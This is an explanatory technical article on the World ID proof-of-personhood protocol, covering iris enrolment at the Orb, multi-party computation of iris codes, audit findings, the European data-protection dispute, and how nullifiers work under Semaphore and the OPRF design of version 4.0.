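# World ID: the protocol for anonymous proof of personhood

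## What World ID proves and who takes part

World ID is a protocol that lets a person prove to a website or app that they are a real human who has not already taken part, without revealing who they are. People enrol in person at a camera device called the Orb, which checks that they are living humans and photographs both irises. After that, a person's phone answers requests from websites with a mathematical proof instead of a name or document. Researchers call this kind of evidence "proof of personhood", meaning evidence that an account belongs to a real human who holds only one such account. The project, called Worldcoin until October 2024 and now World, prefers "proof of human". The company Tools for Humanity builds World ID, and a nonprofit, the World Foundation, oversees it.

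### The Sybil problem

Suppose a coffee chain offers one $10 voucher per person to anyone who opens an account. Someone who opens 500 accounts collects $5,000. If the chain also lets customers vote on a new flavour, that person gets 500 votes. Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one actor poses as many people by opening many accounts. The attacker doesn't need to break in or steal a password. Each account looks fine on its own, so a defence has to establish that no two accounts have the same owner.

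The usual checks don't stop one person from opening many accounts. A CAPTCHA, the picture or text puzzle that many sites put in front of a form, tests whether the user can do something that machines were once bad at. Software now solves many of these puzzles, but even a CAPTCHA that kept out every machine would let one person through 500 times. Requiring a phone number makes each extra account cost as much as a SIM card or a rented number, which deters some people, but others treat it as a business expense.

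Documents come closer, because states try to keep track of who already has one. But one person may hold a passport, a driving licence and an identity card, and a dual citizen may hold two passports. Unless the site can trace all of these to one holder, it will count that person more than once. Tracing them means collecting names and document numbers, which defeats the purpose of an anonymous vote. People without papers also can't take part.

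### Four claims that are easy to confuse

A site may want to know any of four things about a visitor:

- Presence: a human is there at this moment.
- Uniqueness: this human has enrolled only once.
- Continuity: this is the same human as last time.
- Legal identity: this human has a given name in a state's records.

Evidence for one of these can leave the others unproven. A phone may hold a valid proof of uniqueness while a script operates it, and a passport check may confirm someone's name without showing how many accounts they have.

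The World ID app, which became available in more than 150 countries in October 2026, handles three kinds of proof, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). "Proof of Human", the central one, shows that someone is a unique person and requires a visit to an Orb. "Proof of Presence" needs only a quick check on the phone. "Proof of Attributes" uses government documents to confirm a detail such as age or nationality without revealing the holder's legal name or identity.

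In Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026), Tiago Sada, chief product officer at Tools for Humanity, described World ID as closer to a CAPTCHA replacement than to a traditional identity system. That description fits the phone check, which shows little more than presence. The Orb credential is meant to prove much more than any CAPTCHA does, and most of the technical difficulty comes from that additional proof.

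A site can check continuity weakly, by confirming that the same World ID account has returned, or strongly, by comparing faces. The weak check doesn't show who is holding the phone. Zoom has adopted the strong check for video calls through a World product called Deep Face. According to an April 2026 World press release, Deep Face looks for a match among three images: the signed picture from the participant's Orb visit, a selfie taken on the participant's device at the time of the check, and the video frame that the other callers see. A match ties the face on the call to the face that was once presented to an Orb, but a company would need another source to know whether that face belongs to its finance director. The match alone therefore doesn't support the claim, in a report carried by Nusca (2026) in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, that the resulting badge signals that people on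 the call are who they claim to be.

### The parties, and one person's path through the system

Four parties take part. The user is the person who enrols. The issuer checks the user and signs a credential, which is a statement such as "verified as unique by an Orb". The authenticator is the app or wallet that holds the user's keys and credentials and uses them to produce proofs. The relying party is the website or app that asks for a proof and acts on it, like the coffee chain in the example above.

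To open an account with the coffee chain under version 4.0, the design of April 2026, a customer named Ana first installs an authenticator on her phone, which generates keys and enters a new World ID account in a public registry. She then visits an Orb, which checks that she is alive and present, photographs her irises and computes an iris code, a long string of bits, from each. The system compares her codes with those of everyone who enrolled before her. No code matches, so the issuer signs a credential for her account and her phone stores it. A week later she signs up with the coffee chain, whose site sends her authenticator a request naming the chain and the action, "open a customer account". Ana approves, and the authenticator sends back a proof and a number that depends on her, the chain and the action. The site checks the proof, confirms that the number is new, stores it and opens her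 account. If she tries to open another account with a second e-mail address, her authenticator can produce only the same number, and the site rejects the request.

### Hashes, trees, proofs and nullifiers

That exchange depends on four pieces of cryptography. The first is a hash function, which turns any data into a short number of fixed length. The same data always gives the same number, but even the slightest change to the data gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the data from the number.

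A Merkle tree reduces a list to a single hash, called the root. A computer hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value is left. Changing any entry changes the root. Proving that an entry is on the list takes only the neighbouring hashes on its way up to the root, which is 24 hashes for a list of 16.8 million (2 to the power of 24) entries. The older protocol kept users' public keys in a Merkle tree and committed its root to the Ethereum blockchain, according to the copy of the project's whitepaper that WorldDAO hosts. Version 4.0 uses a Merkle tree for its registry of accounts.

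A zero-knowledge proof shows someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Ana's statement was roughly "I control an account in the registry, an issuer has signed a uniqueness credential for it, and this number comes from that account." The coffee chain learns that this is true of one account among millions, but learns nothing about which one.

The number in question is a nullifier. World ID's *Crate world_id_primitives*, part of the code documentation for version 4.0, defines it as a one-time identifier derived from three inputs:

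nullifier = F(user, relying party, action)

The result is the same whenever all three inputs are the same, which lets the coffee chain detect a repeat. If the relying party changes, the result looks unrelated, so the chain and a dating app can't discover that they share a customer by comparing their records. Version 4.0 changed how the function F works and who computes it.

The documentation also describes a "session nullifier", which is used for proofs that belong to a continuing session. World ID warns developers that this value does not guarantee uniqueness. It identifies a request, much like a serial number. A site that counted votes by session nullifier could count the same voter more than once, even if every proof was valid.

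### The organisations and the number of people enrolled

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded the project. World says Altman conceived it with Max Novendstern and Alex Blania, and Bloomberg Law's *Sam Altman's Worldcoin Gets a New Name, and New Hardware* (2024) named Blania as its chief executive. Tools for Humanity, the company that develops the technology, had more than 500 employees before it began laying people off in June 2026, according to *Точна причина невідома* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian site InternetUA that drew on reporting by Business Insider. Several senior people had left in the preceding months, including Adrian Ludwig, who was both chief information security officer and chief architect.

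The World Foundation describes itself as the protocol's independent nonprofit steward. It says it wants World to become an open, decentralised protocol that pays for itself through fees from the applications that use it, as PYMNTS reported in *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions*. For now it raises money by selling WLD, the project's cryptocurrency. In July 2026 it sold about $52 million of WLD to a group of investors led by the investment firm Pantera Capital, who agreed to hold the tokens for a year.

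The latest count dates from the announcement of that sale on 24 July 2026: more than 18 million people verified and more than 475 million proofs used, or about 26 proofs per person. Three months earlier, Axios wrote that about 17.9 million people had "signed up" for World ID, while InternetUA described nearly the same number as people whom Orbs had verified. The two descriptions differ because people can hold a World ID without ever having seen an Orb. In May 2025 most holders had not been scanned, according to the title of Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven't scanned their eyeballs*. The 18 million most plausibly refers to Orb verifications. It comes from the project itself and counts enrolments, which match the number of people only to the extent that the Orb check stops anyone from enrolling twice.

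The company planned in 2023 to verify a billion people, and its 18 million users are under 2 percent of that. Only about 1.1 million of them were in North America in the spring of 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal figure cited by Axios.

### Four versions

Much of the writing about World ID describes an outdated design, so dates matter. The dates below are announcement dates, and some features arrived months later.

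- Version 1.0, early 2023. The original protocol built on Semaphore, an open-source system for proving anonymously that one belongs to a group, as WorldDAO's *Worldcoin Protocol* records. The project as a whole launched on 24 July of that year, going by the third anniversary that Dina (2026) noted in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*.
- Version 2.0, 13 December 2023. Apps could now choose how strong a check to ask for, and Worldcoin's *Introducing World ID 2.0* (2023) promised that people who lost their World ID would be able to reset it at an Orb.
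- Version 3.0, October 2024. This release let users store data from a passport's chip on their phones, added Deep Face, and introduced AMPC, World's name for a way of computing on data that several parties hold in pieces so that none of them sees it, according to The Manila Times (2024).
- Version 4.0, 17 April 2026. An account with several replaceable keys took the place of a credential tied to one device, and Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* also lists account recovery and single-use nullifiers among the changes.

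### What a good design would have to achieve

There is some agreement about what a proof of personhood should do. The first two building blocks in the project's whitepaper are deduplication, meaning that nobody enrols twice, and authentication, meaning that the person who enrolled is the one who uses the credential. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) defines ideal versions of such a system that a real construction has to match. The properties it formalises include resistance to Sybil attacks, authenticated personhood, and unlinkability across contexts. Its notion of personhood is broader than World's. It covers people who are "real, unique, and reputable", and it combines credentials from trusted authorities with credentials that people issue to one another to record real-world dealings. World ID's Orb credential does not attest to reputation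 and has no counterpart to the credentials people issue to one another.

Five properties matter most for judging World ID, including uniqueness and unlinkability. Uniqueness fails if the system admits the same person twice, or if it mistakes a newcomer for someone already enrolled and turns them away. Unlinkability means that relying parties cannot tell that two visits came from the same person, even if they pool their records. A stricter version requires that the issuer and the server operators, who see other parts of the traffic, cannot tell either.

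Outsiders tend to overlook binding to the person, which means that an account stays under the control of the human who enrolled. Idena, a blockchain network, had its members periodically prove that each was a separate human. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) followed it from its launch in August 2019 to a crisis in May 2022 and found that the verification worked, but other people gained control of the accounts. "Puppeteers" took over the secret keys of pools of participants and, at best, paid them for turning up to prove their uniqueness again. A uniqueness check at an Orb, however accurate, doesn't prevent this, because the person who sells access is real and has enrolled only once. Since version 2.0, World has addressed the problem with an optional face check at the moment of use.

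Users need a way to recover a World ID if they lose their phone or someone steals their keys, but recovery can undermine uniqueness. If Ana could replace a lost World ID by enrolling again, she would have two. If the replacement produced new nullifiers, she could collect her voucher a second time, even after the old ID had expired. According to Coinlive, version 4.0 lets users change or revoke keys while keeping the same account, and adds an optional "recovery agent" for those who lose their keys.

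Independence from a single operator concerns who could forge credentials, block people or shut the system down. The whitepaper, in the version that WorldDAO reproduces, says the development, production and operation of the Orb should spread out over time until no single entity controls who gets a World ID. The foundation's July 2026 announcement still described decentralisation as an aim.

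## Checking that a person has not enrolled before

Ana's visit to the Orb is the only time World ID checks that she hasn't enrolled before, and every later proof relies on the result.

### At the Orb

A detailed outside account of enrolment comes from the Bavarian data protection authority, whose decision on the project, BayLDA (2025), describes how versions 1.0 and 2.0 worked:

1. The user consents in the app to the processing of biometric data, confirms that they are at least 18, and holds up a QR code from their phone to the Orb.
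2. Software in the Orb judges whether a real person is standing there, and whether they are wearing a contact lens with a manipulated iris pattern.
3. High-resolution cameras, which also capture infrared light, photograph both irises.
4. The Orb computes an iris code from each picture. A Gabor filter, which responds to fine texture, turns each point of the iris into a complex number. The software keeps only the quarter of the complex plane in which the number falls, and records that as 0s and 1s. This discards detail on purpose, so that a small change of position does little harm.
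5. The Orb signs the codes and sends them over an encrypted connection to servers, which compare them with every code on file.
6. If nothing matches, the servers store the codes and admit the user. If something does, the phone receives a message and the Orb gives a visible and audible signal of refusal.

Admission then meant an entry for the user's public key on a blockchain, where version 4.0 has an issuer sign a credential.

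The Orb deleted the pictures once it had the codes, unless the user gave a second, optional consent. With that consent, it encrypted the face and eye images and sent them to the company for product development. The company told users that sharing the images would spare them another visit if it changed the algorithm. A later redesign, which Least Authority's *Mobile IrisCode Self-Custody Upgrade* (2025) examined, lets users keep their biometric data on their own phones.

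All of this assumes that the Orb does what its makers say. The security company Trail of Bits reviewed its software in August 2023. Trail of Bits' *Worldcoin* (2023) lists 12 issues. The only high-severity issue was a set of memory errors in the library that reads QR codes. Since the Orb reads a code from each visitor's phone, an attacker could have controlled the library's input. The developers fixed this issue, but two others stayed unresolved and three were only partly resolved. The review also found that the iris code was the only personal data to leave the device, according to Biometric Update's *Worldcoin security audit shows safe biometrics handling, limited data collection*. This fits BayLDA's account of users who had not given the second consent.

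The full report, Trail of Bits' *Worldcoin Orb Security Assessment* (2024), warns against treating its findings as a complete list of flaws. The review covered only the software that Tools for Humanity had written for the Orb, as the Spanish-language news site CriptoNoticias pointed out.

That leaves open an objection that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, raised in a 2023 essay: a dishonest Orb maker could invent people. The uniqueness check would not catch them, because an iris code made from random bits matches no enrolled person's code and is accepted as new. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, has published a call for mandatory, regular adversarial testing of the Orb's hardware and firmware. Such tests would make a back door harder to keep hidden, but their results would apply only to the devices that the testers opened.

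### The matching rule

Two photographs of one eye never give exactly the same code, so the servers look for codes that are close enough. Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale MPC*, set out the rule that World ID used. Each code has 12,800 bits and comes with a mask, a second string that marks bits to ignore because, for example, an eyelash hid that part of the iris. The servers compute

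distance = differing bits ÷ usable bits

where a bit is usable only if neither mask hides it. A distance below a fixed threshold counts as a match. Codes from unrelated eyes differ in roughly half their bits, and codes from the same eye in far fewer.

A tilted head shifts the whole code sideways, so the servers try 31 small rotations of each new code. Here is the procedure with 8-bit codes, where a dot stands for a masked bit and the threshold is 0.3:

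| | Code | Differing ÷ usable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| On file | 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 · | | |
| New, as captured | 1 1 1 0 0 · 0 1 | 3 ÷ 6 = 0.50 | no match |
| New, rotated one place left | 1 1 0 0 · 0 1 1 | 1 ÷ 6 = 0.17 | match |

Without the rotation, this person would have enrolled twice. Checking a newcomer's two eyes at 31 rotations each takes 62 comparisons for every person already enrolled.

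### Why scale is hard

Each person already enrolled is another chance of a false match for a newcomer, so with N people enrolled, the expected number of false matches is about N times the false match rate. John Daugman, the computer scientist whose method World adapted, reported a rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in nine million. With a billion people enrolled, that gives 110 false matches per newcomer, and the system would refuse practically everyone. The project's whitepaper gives a rate of 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴, which lowers the expected number to 0.000025. Even at that rate, enrolling a billion people one after another would wrongly turn away about 12,500 of them.

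World's growth suggests that its real false match rate is well below Daugman's. With 18 million people on file, a rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ would give each newcomer about two false matches, and only one newcomer in seven would pass the check. But the growth doesn't confirm the whitepaper's figure of one false match in 40 trillion comparisons. Comparing every pair among nine million people would take about that many comparisons, and the project had far fewer users when it published the whitepaper in 2023. The figure therefore almost certainly comes from a statistical model rather than a count, and such models are hardest to check in the rare cases that matter here.

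The false match rate also depends heavily on how the system combines the two eyes. If both have to match, and errors in one eye are independent of errors in the other, the rates multiply. Daugman's figure squared is 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴, close to the whitepaper's. Bloemen and colleagues, however, describe the second eye and the rotations as protection against missing a returning person, and model them as 62 runs of the same test in which one match is enough. Under that rule, the chance of a false match can be up to 62 times the rate for a single comparison. The audits by Trail of Bits and Least Authority covered software and cryptography and did not measure error rates, so the project's own statement is the only support for the whitepaper's figure.

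### From one database to shares

Until May 2024 the project kept all iris codes in readable form in one database. The codes carried no names, but anyone who held the database and could compute a code from someone's eye could find out whether that person had enrolled. Outsiders also couldn't inspect the service, which the whitepaper copy hosted by WorldDAO lists as the only part of the protocol that was not yet open source.

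The replacement splits each code among several parties and uses multi-party computation (MPC), the general method behind World's AMPC. In the three-party version, software treats each secret number as the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis. It picks the slope at random and gives each party a different point on the line. A single point is compatible with every possible secret, while two points fix the line. One party therefore learns nothing, and any two can recover the code if they pool what they hold. (The real arithmetic uses a finite number system, but the idea is the same.)

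Comparing codes in this form is expensive, because the obvious method makes the parties exchange messages about every bit. Bloemen and colleagues, two of whom worked for the Worldcoin Foundation, avoided this with a change of notation. They wrote a 0 as +1, a 1 as −1 and a masked bit as 0. Multiplying two codes position by position and adding the results gives their dot product, which is the number of agreeing bits minus the number of differing bits. The matching rule becomes

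dot product > (1 − 2 × threshold) × usable bits

For the rotated code in the table, the dot product is 5 − 1 = 4 and the right-hand side is 0.4 × 6 = 2.4, so the codes match, as before. Each party can multiply and add using its own shares, then send one short message per comparison, however long the codes are. For a million stored codes, using dot products cut the traffic from about 3 gigabytes to 2 megabytes. The product of two straight lines is a parabola, which takes three points to determine, so a comparison needs all three parties even though two could reconstruct a code.

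The security argument assumes that the parties follow the protocol as written (that they are "semi-honest") and that a majority of them do not collude. Bloemen and colleagues assumed semi-honest parties, as related research had done, and say that their protocols can be adapted to withstand parties that cheat. They relied on an honest majority for speed.

They measured that speed in several ways, which is one reason why the published figures differ:

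| What they timed | Code comparisons per second |
|---|---|
| Whole protocol, one ordinary processor core | 690,000 |
| Dot products only, 8 Nvidia H100 processors per party | 22.46 billion |
| Threshold tests only, same machines | 5.30 billion |
| Whole protocol, same machines | 4.29 billion |

The last row, 4.29 billion comparisons a second, is the one to use for estimating capacity. Checking a newcomer against each enrolled person takes 62 comparisons, so this rate meets the design target of ten newcomers per second for a database of about 7 million people. Today's 18 million would take nearly three times the hardware, and a billion about 145 times, unless the operators found a way to skip most of the comparisons.

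### Who holds the shares

The version that went live in May 2024 was much weaker than the three-party design. It had two nodes, one run by Tools for Humanity's German company and the other by Worldcoin Europe, a subsidiary of the foundation. According to BayLDA, both nodes received each newcomer's code in readable form. Each node calculated a partial distance between that code and every share it held, and Tools for Humanity added the two results. The system split the new code only afterwards, for storage, so splitting protected people already on file but did not protect newcomers during the check.

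Before the launch, Least Authority's *MPC Protocol for Uniqueness Check Security Audit Report* (2024) compared the two-node code with the project's own description of the protocol and found only small faults, which the developers fixed. But the design had neither a formal specification nor a security proof, and the auditors assumed that it was secure. The audit therefore showed only that the code followed the design.

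A three-node version, which also hid the masks, existed by November 2024. Least Authority's *SMPC Protocol (Second Review) Security Audit Report* (2024) found no errors in how it implemented the main algorithms, though it still lacked an exact specification. The auditors were more worried about who would run it. Worldcoin and Tools for Humanity were to operate two of the three nodes, and two shares are enough to rebuild a code, so the third node gave no protection against the project itself. All three nodes were to run on Amazon's cloud. The auditors also warned that a single node that stopped following the protocol, perhaps after a break-in, could compromise the whole system. They recommended more independent operators, more than one cloud provider, and either a protocol that tolerates cheating or a technical way to enforce honest behaviour.

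World's 2025 deployment of AMPC went some way towards the first of these by bringing in Nethermind, a blockchain engineering company, and three universities: FAU Erlangen-Nuremberg in Germany, KAIST in South Korea and UC Berkeley. The protocol of Bloemen and colleagues makes three shares, so we can't tell from the list of four organisations who holds which. The risk to users is that two holders might collude, or be compromised by the same attacker or compelled by the same court order, and these four are clearly better in that respect than two sister companies. Nethermind is not a complete outsider, however, since WorldDAO's copy of the whitepaper names it among the firms that audited the protocol in 2023. Using independent holders also makes the protocol slower, because the 2024 design assumed that all the nodes would sit in one data centre.

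### Ways to enrol twice

The redesign keeps biometric data on the user's phone, which splits the iris code and sends one share to each server. Users, who have the strongest motive to cheat, could now tamper with the code or its shares. To prevent this, the phone must attach zero-knowledge proofs that it computed the code from the iris image and split it correctly.

Least Authority's *MPC Circuit Security Audit Report* (2025) found three direct ways around this. The first was to choose an enormous slope for the line. The phone chooses the slope, which is meant to be random, and there was no check on its range. With an enormous slope, the arithmetic wrapped around at the wrong point, and the shares described a line that no longer passed through the real code. Each new slope produced a different wrong code, so the same eye could enroll many times as a new person. The second way was to use a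 different slope for each server. The third was to prove that one iris code came from a real image and then submit shares of another, which worked because the servers never checked that the two codes matched.

The auditors rated all three critical and called them straightforward to exploit. By 7 March 2025 the developers had fixed these and the six other issues in the report. They left open two suggestions for making it harder to extract information about a code from its shares by statistical methods. The flaws show how much now depends on small checks in the servers' code, but they are not evidence that anyone enrolled twice, because the auditors reviewed unfinished code that was not yet part of the live system.

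A correct "no match" can still lead to a duplicate. *BioBind* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) examines the steps between the verdict and the credential. If Ana opens two enrolment sessions at the same moment, neither finds her on file and both verdicts are correct, but she receives two credentials if the system acts on both. If the servers check one code but store another, Ana is missing from the database and can enrol again later.

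To rule this out, Wang and colleagues require that the code checked, the code stored and the code behind the credential all come from one capture. The update must add exactly that code to the database, the verdict must be correct, and the database must not have changed since the verdict. They conclude that the published sources on World ID's matching protocol do not establish that outsiders can verify what enters the database, or that a verdict is still valid when the system acts on it.

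They compared published designs and did not audit the live system, which may well have unpublished safeguards. The system of Bloemen and colleagues has a published partial safeguard. It handles newcomers in batches of 32 and compares the members of each batch with one another, which would catch Ana if both her sessions landed in the same batch.

### Erasure, and whether shares are personal data

European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but World ID needs a record of everyone who has enrolled. If Ana could erase her codes, she could enrol again, and so could someone banned from a website. The project gave this as its reason for refusing erasure. It offered an "unverify" option only from 2 April to 8 May 2024. After the move to MPC, it argued that it had deleted the codes and that the remaining shares were not personal data.

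BayLDA disagreed, as it announced in *First results of the “Worldcoin” investigation* (2024). It reprimanded the foundation for having stored codes in readable form. It also ordered the foundation to erase the codes and shares collected through its European business between 24 July 2023 and 13 December 2024, and to give users a way to erase theirs. The foundation must now obtain explicit consent before it stores anyone's data for comparison with people who enroll later. It had asked for consent only to the first check, and had based the storage on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that needs no consent.

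The foundation replied to the regulator that even whole iris codes were not personal data, because they had no names attached and nobody else had the cameras and algorithm needed to reproduce them. It considered the shares even safer, since merging them was forbidden and practically impossible, and a thief would have to break into both databases.

BayLDA rejected this for two main reasons. First, both node operators had to follow the foundation's instructions, so the foundation could have the shares merged whenever it liked. Second, the purpose of the shares is to distinguish one person from all others, and they serve that purpose every day without being merged.

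The 2025 deployment largely meets the first point. BayLDA acknowledged that the answer might differ if an independent third party held some of the shares on its own authority. The second point is much harder to resolve through engineering, because shares that couldn't single Ana out would be useless for stopping her from enrolling twice.

The foundation has appealed, and the deadlines for erasure start only when the decision is final. World says that the ruling concerns outdated practices and that its current system complies with the law, according to BeInCrypto's *German Regulator Orders Worldcoin to Delete User Iris Scans*.

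## Proving it anonymously: from Semaphore to World ID 4.0

After the iris check, Ana is one of several million people on a list, and she has to show websites that she is on it without showing which entry is hers. In versions 1.0 to 3.0, her phone did nearly all of this alone, using Semaphore. In version 4.0, the phone asks a group of outside servers for help. This fixes problems with lost and stolen keys, but enough of those servers acting together could undo everyone's anonymity.

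### The original design

Ana's phone first generates a random secret, which has no connection to her irises. It hashes the secret to get a public number called the identity commitment:

identity commitment = H(secret)

H is Poseidon, a hash function that takes little computation inside a zero-knowledge proof. The Orb signs the commitment together with the iris code, and if no enrolled code matches, World's server adds the commitment to a Merkle tree. The tree has a depth of 30, according to *Worldcoin Semaphore*, an analysis by L2BEAT, a site that examines systems built on Ethereum. It has room for about 1.07 billion people, just over the project's target.

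Adding each person to Ethereum separately would have used about a million units of "gas", the network's measure of computing work, and cost over $100 at the prices WorldDAO cites. The server therefore adds people in batches. A batch of 100 uses about 350,000 units in total, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that the server updated the tree correctly. WorldDAO's *Protocol* acknowledges that this proof doesn't show that the new commitments came from an Orb. Sites therefore had to trust the server's operator not to add invented people, even though the same whitepaper elsewhere calls the Orb the only trusted component.

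When an app asks for a proof, the phone computes two more hashes:

external nullifier = H(app ID, action)

nullifier = H(external nullifier, identity nullifier)

The identity nullifier is part of Ana's secret. These formulas follow Worldcoin's *Protocol Internals*, an early developer guide. The code of World ID's *walletkit-core 0.15.2* also derives the nullifier from the identity, the app and the action.

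The phone then proves that it holds a secret whose hash is a leaf of the tree, and that the nullifier comes from the same secret. The app receives the tree's root, the external nullifier and the nullifier, but not the secret or the leaf. It accepts only recent roots, which also hide each user among more people than older roots would, because the tree keeps growing.

The proof can also carry a "signal", a message such as a vote or the address of a wallet that should receive a payment. The signal is one of the proof's inputs, so if someone intercepts Ana's vote for hazelnut and changes it to vanilla, verification fails.

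### Two votes in one app and one in another

Suppose Ana votes twice on the coffee chain's new flavour and once in a chess club's election. The numbers below are invented and shortened:

| What Ana does | External nullifier | Signal | Nullifier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes at the coffee chain | 5c1e | hazelnut | 91ab | counted |
| Votes there again | 5c1e | vanilla | 91ab | rejected |
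| Votes at the chess club | e07d | Boris | 3f62 | counted |

The coffee chain can tell that one person tried to vote twice, but not who. If it compares records with the chess club, they find 91ab in one list and 3f62 in the other. To connect the two, they would need Ana's identity nullifier, which is far too long to guess. They can't recover it from the public commitment either, because nobody can run the hash backwards.

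This protects Ana only from links through the proof itself. If she gives both organisations the same e-mail address, or uses the same wallet address as her signal, they can still match her. An app that lets people repeat an action can also track them from one time to the next. WorldDAO therefore recommends a separate context for each permitted use, such as one per month for a monthly payment. Yet "Sign in with Worldcoin" used the nullifier as a permanent user ID, so a site could recognise a user on every visit.

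### Stolen secrets, resets and metadata

The whole design depends on a single secret. Anyone who copies it from Ana's phone can compute her nullifier for any app and action they can name, including votes she cast years ago, and search for it in leaked or public records. TACEO, which built the servers for version 4.0, gives this as the main reason for replacing the design.

If Ana replaces her secret, she gets new nullifiers everywhere and can claim a second voucher. World can remove her old commitment from the tree, but nothing on the chain shows that the old and new nullifiers belong to one person.

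Information can also leak before the phone makes the proof. To build it, the phone needs the hashes on the path from Ana's leaf to the root. At a billion users, downloading the whole tree would take several gigabytes, so the phone sends her commitment to an indexing server, which returns the path. That server can connect her commitment to her internet address. WorldDAO calls this a minor breach of privacy and suggests anonymising networks, or a form of lookup that hides the query from the server. The leak seems more serious to me if the server's operator also has the enrolment records, because the operator could then connect the request to an iris code.

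### What reviewers found in the old code

Least Authority's *Worldcoin Protocol Cryptography Security Audit Report* (2023) found no errors in how World's code implemented Semaphore. Its main concerns were about the underlying cryptography. The proofs depended on an elliptic curve called BN254, which researchers once rated at 128 bits of security, meaning that an attack would take about 2¹²⁸ steps. Better attacks had reduced that to between 96 and 110 bits, below the 112 that the US standards agency NIST requires. Someone who broke the curve could forge proofs and vote as often as they liked, but could not use the break to learn who cast the genuine votes.

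The developers said that they would move to a stronger curve once Ethereum supported one, but version 4.0's published code, in World ID's *proof.rs*, still uses BN254. The auditors had also estimated the strength of Poseidon, as configured, at about 114 bits. Version 4.0 switched to Poseidon2, a successor designed to resist the attack behind that estimate.

Another concern was the "trusted setup". Groth16, the proof system in both designs, needs public parameters that someone computes from random numbers, and anyone who keeps those numbers can forge proofs. The usual safeguard is a ceremony with many contributors, which is secure if at least one of them destroys their part. Worldcoin had generated the parameters for the batch updates by itself, but it held a ceremony after the audit. For users' own proofs, it kept the parameters from a ceremony the Semaphore team had held in May 2022, although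 the auditors recommended a new one.

L2BEAT publishes a procedure for checking that the keys on the blockchain match the compiled circuit (the list of equations that a proof must satisfy) and the setup files. The procedure can't yet confirm that the compiled circuit came from the source code, because the compiler version the developers used produces a different file every time it runs.

### Accounts with replaceable keys

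World began opening the source code of version 4.0 to outside developers in April 2026, according to Axios. In the new design, Ana has a numbered account in a contract called WorldIDRegistry, which runs on World Chain, the project's own blockchain. The account lists the public keys of her authenticators, so her phone and laptop can each have a key. If she loses the phone, she can replace its key without changing her account number.

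The optional recovery agent that Coinlive describes can restore access to an account, so it can presumably also take the account over. A careless or dishonest agent could therefore do serious harm.

Nullifiers now depend on the account number instead of a secret on the phone, which is why they survive a change of keys. But an account number is easy to guess, so the formula needs a secret from somewhere else. It comes from an oblivious pseudorandom function (OPRF), a keyed function that servers evaluate without seeing the input. World ID's *world-id-proof 0.8.1* and the related code show how it works:

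1. The coffee chain, which has registered as a relying party, signs a request that contains its ID, the action, a random number and an expiry time.
2. Ana's phone hashes her account number, the action and the chain's ID, and turns the result into a point P on an elliptic curve. It multiplies P by a random number β to disguise it.
3. The phone proves that it holds a key to some account in the registry and that it built the disguised point correctly. It sends the proof, the point and the chain's signed request to the OPRF nodes.
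4. Each node multiplies the point by its share of a secret key k. The phone combines enough of the answers to get k × β × P, and checks a proof that the nodes used the right key.
5. The phone removes β and hashes k × P. The result is the nullifier.
6. The phone produces the final proof for the chain. It shows that the nullifier is correct and that an issuer signed an unexpired credential for the same account.

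The disguise works like this with ordinary numbers. If P is 5 and β is 3, the phone sends 15, so the nodes never receive the 5. They multiply 15 by their key, 7, and return 105. The phone divides by 3 to get 35, which is 7 × 5. With ordinary numbers, anyone could find the key by dividing 105 by 15, but nobody knows a practical way to do the equivalent on an elliptic curve with today's computers.

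A thief with Ana's phone key can no longer compute her old nullifiers alone. TACEO's claim that such a thief cannot reconstruct any of them is too strong. IPTF, an Ethereum group that documents privacy techniques, points out that someone who controls the user's device can ask the nodes again. In World ID they would also need a signed request from the site, but they could get one by visiting the site and starting the same action, if it was still open. Revoking the stolen key should stop this once the nodes no longer accept older versions of the registry.

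### Single-use nullifiers, sessions and old proofs

In version 4.0 a nullifier is meant to be used once, so returning visitors use a session instead. When Ana first proves her uniqueness, her authenticator can create a session ID, which World ID's *world-id-primitives 0.9.0* computes from her account number and a seed. On later visits she proves that the session ID belongs to the same account.

The authenticator picks a random action for each session proof, so the nullifier inside it is new every time and the proof can't show uniqueness. A site that wants one account per person has to check a normal nullifier at sign-up and use sessions only for later logins.

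Worldcoin's *Add World ID to your app*, a guide for version 4.0, still recommends a setting called "orbLegacy" for proof of human and has developers turn on acceptance of legacy proofs, so old proofs seem likely to remain in use for some time. But the old and new formulas give Ana unrelated nullifiers for the same action. A site that accepted both old and new proofs could count her twice unless it had a way to match the two nullifiers, and the guide doesn't describe one.

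### What someone with the OPRF key could learn

Semaphore's nullifiers couldn't be guessed because each contained a long random number that only one phone held. In version 4.0, the only secret in the formula is the OPRF key. Judging by the code, this creates a weakness that Semaphore didn't have, although there are no reports of anyone exploiting it.

Someone with the full key could take the coffee chain's ID and the action "open a customer account", compute the nullifier for account 1, account 2 and so on, and look for each one in the chain's records. In TACEO's tests, a server took 2.6 milliseconds to handle a request, including 1.9 milliseconds to check the user's proof. Without that check, each account would take 0.7 milliseconds, so one such server could go through 18 million accounts in about three and a half hours.

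The result would be a list of account numbers without names. But the same number would appear at every site Ana had used, so her activity could be linked across sites, and a single site that knew her name would be enough to identify her at all of them. The records needed for such a search may also be easy to collect, because Worldcoin tells sites in its guide to send each proof to a World server for checking, so nullifiers from many sites pass through one place.

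The published specifications support this reading. IPTF warns that enough colluding nodes can reconstruct every nullifier for any identifier they know, and that identifiers drawn from a small set can be guessed. TACEO's *Node Operators* likewise bases its security on the assumption that fewer nodes than the threshold collude. World ID describes the identifier of an OPRF key as the ID of a relying party, which suggests a separate key for each site. That may limit the damage, since a thief who stole one key would expose only one site's users. But nodes that colluded to rebuild one key could presumably rebuild the others.

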